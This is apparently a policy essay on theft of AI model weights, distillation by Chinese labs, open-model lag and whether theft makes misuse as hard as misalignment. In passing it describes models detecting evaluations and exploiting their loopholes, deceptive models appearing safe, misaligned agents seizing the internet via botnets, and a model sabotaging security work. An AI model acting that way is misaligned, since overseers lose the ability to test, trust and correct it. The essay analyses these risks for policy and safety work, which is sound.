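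Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. The newest accusations that Moonshot and DeepSeek copied GPT-6 Astra come mainly from anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published account records or training data to support them. Similar answers from the models would not prove copying either. The agencies and American companies have obvious reasons to blame Chinese competitors. Their broad accusation is still plausible because several of them report the same activity on their own systems, but the claims about particular models are weaker.

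Distillation can copy only what a model outputs to customers. Fable's filters block exploit generation and most biology research, so a company that distils Fable should collect few examples of either. Kimi K3's failure to produce the most serious exploits is consistent with this, although Moonshot may have trained it less on hacking.

A good laboratory can develop some of the missing abilities itself. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu improved GLM-5.3 by having it practise hacking in controlled environments. That takes chips, time and skill, whereas someone who stole the weights behind Fable would have the hidden abilities immediately.

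Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that China's shortage of computing power alone should put it about 13 months behind, but its best models are only about six and a half months behind. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which it compares to having four times as many chips. These estimates are consistent, but if both are right, the ingenuity of Chinese engineers, which 80,000 Hours also praises, explains little of how China has caught up.

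### Whether better defences would lengthen the lag

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers. Help Net Security adds that a developer can move suspects to a weaker model without telling them, or add random noise to answers. Noise can make the model less useful to honest customers, though.

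Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences cut the data that distillers harvested by about 90 to 99%. It reports the same reduction in the reasoning they extracted. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. Outsiders have not checked these figures, and Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects.

Even if the figures are right, distillers may have moved elsewhere. IBTimes UK reports claims that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences they reportedly found looser. If a laboratory got half its data from each company and Anthropic cut off 95% of what the laboratory took from it, the laboratory would lose 47.5% of its data, but it could make up the loss by roughly doubling what it took from OpenAI.

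If every developer adopted defences that worked, Chinese models might fall closer to 13 months behind. That would strengthen the case for access controls, because people without an account would wait longer for an equivalent model. It would also make stealing the weights more valuable, because a thief would be ahead of everyone else for longer.

### The months a thief gains

The time gained depends on when the thief takes the weights. Suppose a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, which is an assumption, and an open equivalent appears *L* months after the release. If the thief steals the model *t* months after its completion, the gain is

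3 + *L* − *t* months.

If the lag is four to seven months, a state that steals a model's weights as soon as the model is finished gains seven to ten months. The last column of the table uses the 13-month lag that China might have without distillation.

| When the theft happens | Months gained if *L* = 4 | If *L* = 7 | If *L* = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On completion | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| On release | 4 | 7 | 13 |
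| Three months after release | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Six months after release | 0 | 1 | 7 |

If open models stay only months behind, stealing a model that has been on sale for half a year is hardly worth a state's best espionage operation. The most valuable models to steal are the newest internal ones. Some, like the one Anthropic disclosed in August, may never go on sale. A state that stole one would keep its advantage over the public until someone published an equivalent.

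The thief would lose some of these months getting the model to run. The Chinese government might also gain less than the table suggests because it may be able to use its own companies' models before they publish them. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing the model.

For terrorists who can get a stolen model only if the state's copy escapes, the theft matters only if that happens before open models catch up. At an illustrative escape rate of 5% a year, the chance of an escape within seven to ten months is about 3 to 4%.

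### What defenders could do with the time

Without a theft, trusted defenders can use a new closed model for four to seven months before attackers can download an equivalent. If a state steals the model as soon as it is finished, that one attacker instead gets it three months before any outside defender does.

Defenders have used such a head start before. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models were widely available. A state with a stolen copy could have found some of the same flaws during that time and exploited them before anyone fixed them.

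However, finding a flaw protects nobody until users have installed the fix. In tests by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox browser fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that this took only $1,000 worth of computing power. A few extra months therefore help most where updates are quick and automatic, and much less in a hospital that installs them once a year.

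Seven to ten months is very little time to prepare for a biological attack. The Covid-19 vaccines, the fastest new vaccines ever made, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisations, and their makers knew which virus they were fighting. Before an attack, defenders would have to prepare for many possible pathogens, through measures such as stockpiling masks and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Governments rarely complete such programmes within a year.

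Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, thinks people exaggerated the danger even for hacking. He argued in autumn 2026 that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been more or less fine. Attacks would have increased, but the change would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". His main evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3.

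A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October", came in late October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by his view but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

We can also infer less from his evidence about a leak in April than he suggests. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been working with Mythos for more than four months. If they had fixed many of the worst flaws, that might be why little happened at first. In April, a thief or the public would have faced software that nobody had yet checked with such a model.

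Open models also help defenders. According to Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*, the security company Tenzai used Zhipu's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in real organisations' networks. A stolen copy does not help defenders, but it reaches far fewer attackers than an open release.

### What happens if Chinese developers stop publishing

The lags come from a period when Chinese companies published their best models, and that period may be ending. In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson wrote that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

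The companies may be responding partly to their government. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. It would also ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

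Other advanced models would need an export licence for their weights. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need one if it met any of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this, and the largest used about a fifth as many.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
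- It ranks among the world's top ten. The draft does not say whose ranking counts, and a high place on a single measure might be enough.

The draft may be less restrictive than it sounds. It exempts weights that are already public, which gives companies a reason to publish new models before the rules take effect. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times) reports that the government also promises easier procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that access through an API would remain outside the restrictions. The public could comment until 15 November, so the final rules may differ.

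If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, small states and terrorists might wait years for an equivalent of a closed American model. If the lag grew to 24 months, a state that stole a model on completion would have it 27 months before an open equivalent appeared, instead of seven to ten. If the state's copy had a 5% chance of leaking each year, the chance of a leak during those 27 months would be about 11%.

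China would lose much less, because its government could still use models that its companies did not publish. People who cannot build or distil a model would lose the most, and they would have more reason to steal one or buy a stolen copy.

If Chinese companies withheld their weights, those weights would also become worth stealing. GLM-5.3's weights are public, so nobody needs to break into Zhipu to get them, but a foreign intelligence service or a criminal might want a model that Alibaba keeps private. If a company removes hacking abilities only from the version it publishes, any unmodified copy it keeps is also a target. Withholding weights therefore protects the public only if the Chinese companies can keep them secure too.

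Reducing dangerous abilities before publication helps because nobody can download an ability the model never learned. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from the training data is a good compromise but not perfect. A skilled user might train some of the ability back in. People can also keep using GLM-5.3, however strict later releases become.

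### Whether short lags save the argument

Theft may well add little to the long-term danger from hacking, because it brings the capability forward by only seven to ten months, though those months could still be harmful. A defender of access controls could argue that theft therefore hardly matters, but the same reasoning implies that the controls achieve little once everyone can download an equivalent model. At that point Premise 1, that an actor can reach the dangerous capability only through the developer, is false for everyone instead of only for the thief.

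An open release weakens Greenblatt's argument more than theft by a careful state would, because it makes the model available to the terrorists his controls were meant to stop.

When open models are years behind, access controls keep a capability from most people who would misuse it for that time, but a thief has those years to use it and perhaps lose control of it. Weight security therefore matters most when the case for access controls is strongest.

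When open models are four to seven months behind, the tractability claim is defensible only as a claim about delay. Controls can keep a new capability from most dangerous actors for a few months, and society can use that time to fix software or prepare other defences. This is close to the resilience view. The delay is valuable against hacking, because defenders can do a lot in half a year. But if a biological capability takes years to defend against, a few months' delay would not make misuse manageable, even if no state ever stole the weights.

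## Whether theft narrows the gap between misuse and misalignment

The tractability claim is that misuse is manageable and that it is an easier problem than misalignment. Someone who accepts that weight theft makes misuse much harder to prevent can still believe that misalignment is harder. But theft could make misuse unmanageable, and that part of the claim would then be false even if misuse were still the easier problem.

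### Why stopping theft still looks easier

Security engineers have the clear goal of stopping anyone from copying the weights without permission. RAND has listed the routes a thief might take and the defences against them. Nobody has a comparable list for misalignment. Researchers disagree about how a highly capable model might come to pursue harmful goals, and they have no agreed way to show that a particular model does not.

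Companies can also test their security by attacking it. A developer could put a dummy file the size of its model on its servers and hire a team to copy it out. Suppose that 30 separate attempts all fail. If such attempts really succeeded 10% of the time, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be only

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04,

so the developer could be fairly confident that the true rate was lower. Greenblatt wants to test his monitoring in a similar way. In the Redwood Research post, biologists and language-model experts try to put about 50 varied bioterrorism questions to the model, and the controls pass only if they would very probably catch the team.

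Tests of alignment are harder to trust than tests of access controls, which work the same way for a tester as for an attacker. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 30 good results are weak evidence about what it will do elsewhere.

Companies' plans also address misalignment less thoroughly than misuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. It found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", because companies mostly described open research directions instead of measures they would take. This doesn't show that the companies' security is good, since the study scored written commitments and even the best policy, Anthropic's,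 got only 34%.

Some researchers are more hopeful about misalignment. One argues on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that detecting it in early AGI systems "seems tractable", and that developers can probably get by without a deep understanding of how their models work. If that is right, misuse and misalignment are closer in difficulty than the tractability claim assumes, regardless of what states can steal.

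### Where security has the same difficulties

An attack team can only show that a system resists attackers of similar ability. No company can hire a team as large and skilled as the one behind a top-priority state operation. A friendly government could lend its own hackers, but it would have reasons not to reveal their best methods. Nobody has yet demonstrated SL5 for a model that serves customers. Alignment researchers have a related problem when they test a model that may be more capable than they are.

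Security can also fail without anyone noticing. Under Greenblatt's plan, a developer that catches too many would-be attackers knows to tighten its controls. A developer that doesn't know it has lost its weights gets no such warning and will probably keep using the defences that failed. Misalignment raises much the same worry, since a deceptive model might look safe until it was too late to correct it. But investigators who discover a theft two years later can still use what they learn to protect the next model, whereas people might not get a second chance after a sufficiently bad loss of control.

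Competition discourages companies from solving either problem. Situational Awareness describes security as a tragedy of the commons, in which measures that slow research by 10% may hurt one company against its competitors even though the country would be better off if every company adopted them. At 90% of full speed, American companies would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts China six to seven months behind. If one theft would wipe out a lead of 6.5 months, the measures would preserve more of the lead than they cost if they cut the yearly chance of theft by more than

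1.2 / 6.5 ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percentage points. That is a large reduction, and someone who thinks theft is unlikely, or that the measures would not work, could reasonably refuse to pay for it on these grounds alone. Preventing misuse would be an additional benefit, but much of it would go to people outside the company.

Likewise, a company that delays a model to study its alignment loses sales, while everyone shares the benefit. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

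### How theft makes misalignment worse

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two for alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. A developer can take that time only if it doesn't expect a less careful rival to overtake it. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, but one to two months would leave none. China already lags by less than he wanted, and it could close most of the remaining gap by stealing the newest American model.

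According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would probably shorten the time for alignment work, take resources away from it, and make the United States and China less likely to cooperate on safety research. The secrecy it encouraged would probably also make public debate harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that theft would complicate global coordination. For example, if two governments agreed to pause, their agreement would do little to stop a third from running a stolen copy.

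ChinaTalk is more optimistic about slowing down, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the American lead might hardly change. This reasoning works for distillation, which requires a model that customers can use, but a thief can take the weights before the model goes on sale. If a developer kept a finished model private for nine months instead of three, a state that stole it on completion would have it nine months before the public did. Holding models back for safety testing therefore makes weight security more important.

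Losing a lead to theft doesn't have to start a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the winner of a race gets a decisive advantage only if it keeps control of its AI, which is less likely if it develops the AI quickly and less cautiously. A government that believed them would have reason to stay careful even after a theft. They also note that a country can lose much of its lead through operations less ambitious than stealing weights, so securing the weights would not guarantee anyone time to work on safety.

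President Donald Trump seems unlikely to be persuaded to slow AI development. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he opposed slowing it and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei wants to slow down, but he also wants the United States and other democracies to stay ahead of China, which limits how much slowing he can accept.

The stolen copy is also dangerous in itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A state that steals a model gets one the developer has trained, but decides for itself how closely to inspect it and whether to hold it back. The state also has to replace the developer's monitoring, which might have caught a misbehaving AI agent as well as a dangerous customer.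 Training that removes the model's refusals might also weaken its other restraints.

Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* claims that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than American ones, but only in passing, while arguing for limits on chip sales. An intelligence service might contain a stolen model better than its developer does. If the service ran the model on an isolated network to hide the theft, that would also make it harder for the model to escape.

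A Chinese thief would find it harder to turn the stolen model into a more capable one. According to Transformer, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. For now, the greater danger from less careful development may therefore come from American companies that rush development after a theft, since they have the chips to build the next model quickly.

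All of this makes misalignment worse, so it cannot show that misuse is the harder problem. Let *U* be the chance of a catastrophe from misuse and *M* the chance of one from misalignment, both without theft. Suppose that theft adds *u* to the first and *m* to the second. Misuse becomes the more likely catastrophe only if

*u* − *m* > *M* − *U*.

In an invented example, misuse has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and misalignment has a 10% chance. If theft adds five percentage points to each, the chances become 7% and 15%, which are still eight points apart. Misuse would become the greater risk only if theft added over eight points more to it than to misalignment. The chance of a catastrophe is only a rough guide to how tractable a problem is, but someone who considered a 2% risk manageable might not say the same of 7%, even if misalignment was still the greater danger.

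### Three meanings of "tractable"

How theft affects the comparison between misuse and misalignment depends on what people mean when they call a problem tractable. They may mean that a solution exists, that somebody will pay for it, or that it will be ready in time.

| | Stopping dangerous customers | Keeping weights from a top state | Aligning a highly capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it solvable in principle? | Very probably | Probably, though some experts doubt it | Nobody knows |
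| Will someone pay the price? | Probably | Not one company alone, but perhaps governments | For research, yes; for long delays, mostly not |
| Will it be ready in time? | It can be, for hosted models | Not for the models of 2026 | It depends on when models could escape control |

If "tractable" means solvable in principle, theft leaves most of the gap between misuse and misalignment. The engineering defence against theft may fail, but people can at least describe what they would build and why it should work.

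Theft narrows the gap much more in how easily developers can charge customers for safety measures. Greenblatt would charge perhaps five times the normal price for a model that can answer advanced biology questions, partly to cover monitoring, so the customers who create the risk would pay to control it. A developer cannot pass on the burden of SL5 so easily, because much of it is slower research. The burden of delaying a model for alignment work is also mainly lost time.

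Weight security probably still attracts support more easily than delay does. It protects a company's property and a country's lead, so a government that refuses to slow AI down for safety might pay for security to keep that lead. AI Lab Watch suggests that strong security could also make a company the government's preferred partner, which would give the company a commercial reason to improve security before its competitors do.

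Theft makes misuse most like misalignment in its timing. A developer can start monitoring customers on the day it releases a model, but it has to secure the weights before it finishes training. Models that could help a state with hacking or weapons research already exist, while even the SL5 Task Force aims to reach SL5 security only in 2028 or 2029. Weight security is therefore already late if states are among the dangerous actors. If the only concern is terrorists and ordinary criminals, companies at about SL3 may be just in time, provided that no state loses a copy it has stolen.

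Developers may also need to align their models before they reach SL5. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's guess, but if he is right, developers need much better control of their models by some time between March and September 2027.

AI might speed up both security and alignment work. AI Lab Watch expects it to accelerate some security projects dramatically before SL5 becomes necessary, and suggests that companies start with the work AI can't speed up and the work that would let AI do more of the rest. AI can also help with alignment research, but developers then have to decide how far to trust research by a model that may be misaligned. Such a model could also sabotage security work, though people could still hire an attack team to check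 the result.
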